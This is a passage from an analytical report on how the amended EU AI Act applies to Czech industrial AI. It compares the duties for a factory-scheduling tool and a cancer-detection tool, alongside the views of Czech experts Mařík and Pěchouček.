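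Pěchouček's position is harder to determine. According to E15 (2026), he sees AI mainly as a new kind of threat and warns of upheaval in the labour market, cleverer fraud and programs that influence how people think. He also said that AI is now carrying out cyberattacks, as he had long predicted. CTU (2026) reports that in another interview he regretted that research on AI ethics and safety has too little impact given how fast AI is developing. None of this is a call for a particular law, and someone with these worries could still think the AI Act addresses the wrong dangers.

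The Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, which organised the March 2025 conference where Mařík spoke, has no known public position on how much to regulate in advance.

Mařík's 2018 remarks put him on Jourová's side about autonomous weapons and brain implants for healthy people, where he wanted a limit before the technology went further. Pěchouček told Goldbergerová that the biggest danger is that people gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves, and Mařík had expressed a similar fear in Reflex about algorithms. Mařík left the remedy to each individual. He has not said whether ordinary commercial software should need a check before sale.

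### Two of Mařík's examples under the amended Act

The Act treats AI unevenly, as shown by two of the systems Mařík praised in 2018, one that plans factory production and one that finds cancer cells in medical images.

Suppose a manufacturer buys software that assigns orders to machines. If a failure would only delay orders, the software is not a safety component, and Annex III does not list ordinary factory scheduling, so the software is not high-risk and its provider needs no conformity assessment. This is the normal outcome. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it said that the great majority of AI systems in use would carry no additional legal duties, and i-star.cz's *Evropský akt o umělé inteligenci a Česká republika* describes most common applications similarly.

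The cancer tool counts as high-risk because software for diagnosis is a medical device and normally needs an outside check under EU device law.

| | Production planning | Cancer detection |
|---|---|---|
| Usual category | Not high-risk | High-risk (Annex I) |
| Provider's duties before sale | None specific to high-risk AI | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management |
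| Conformity assessment | None under the Act | By an outside body, as part of the medical device procedure |
| Provider's duties after sale | None specific to high-risk AI | Monitor performance and report serious incidents |
| User's duties | Support staff's knowledge of AI | The same, and also follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and keep its logs |
| High-risk duties start | Not applicable | 2 August 2028 |

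A chatbot in either product would add the transparency duties.

Small changes to the planning software can put it in a different category. If it also assigns tasks to workers based on how fast each has worked, it falls under the employment uses in Annex III. The provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, although it could do the conformity assessment itself. The factory would have to tell its workers about the system. If the software can also stop a robot to protect a worker, its safety function comes under the machinery regulation.

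The Act adds less than the long list for the cancer tool suggests. Soeder told Hacker and colleagues that medical device law already implicitly requires much of what is on it, including good data and attention to bias. She wanted the body that inspects her company's products to add the AI requirements to its existing checklist, and said a separate assessment would be extremely burdensome, especially for smaller companies. The Act provides for a single procedure, but its success depends on having enough inspection bodies that understand AI, and interviewees doubted their capacity. The Commission may also lift some duplicate duties.

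The Act therefore places only a light direct burden on industrial AI of the kind Mařík helped develop. A company selling a scheduling system mainly has to check that it has classified the product correctly, and check again when it adds a feature. The Act is unlikely to be the main reason Czech manufacturers commissioned so little research from CIIRC, especially since no high-risk duties applied when Mařík described the problem. Uncertainty about the rules could still have had some effect. Companies in the German study spoke of avoiding AI or high-risk products altogether, and a small manufacturer without a lawyer may not know that its planning software is exempt.
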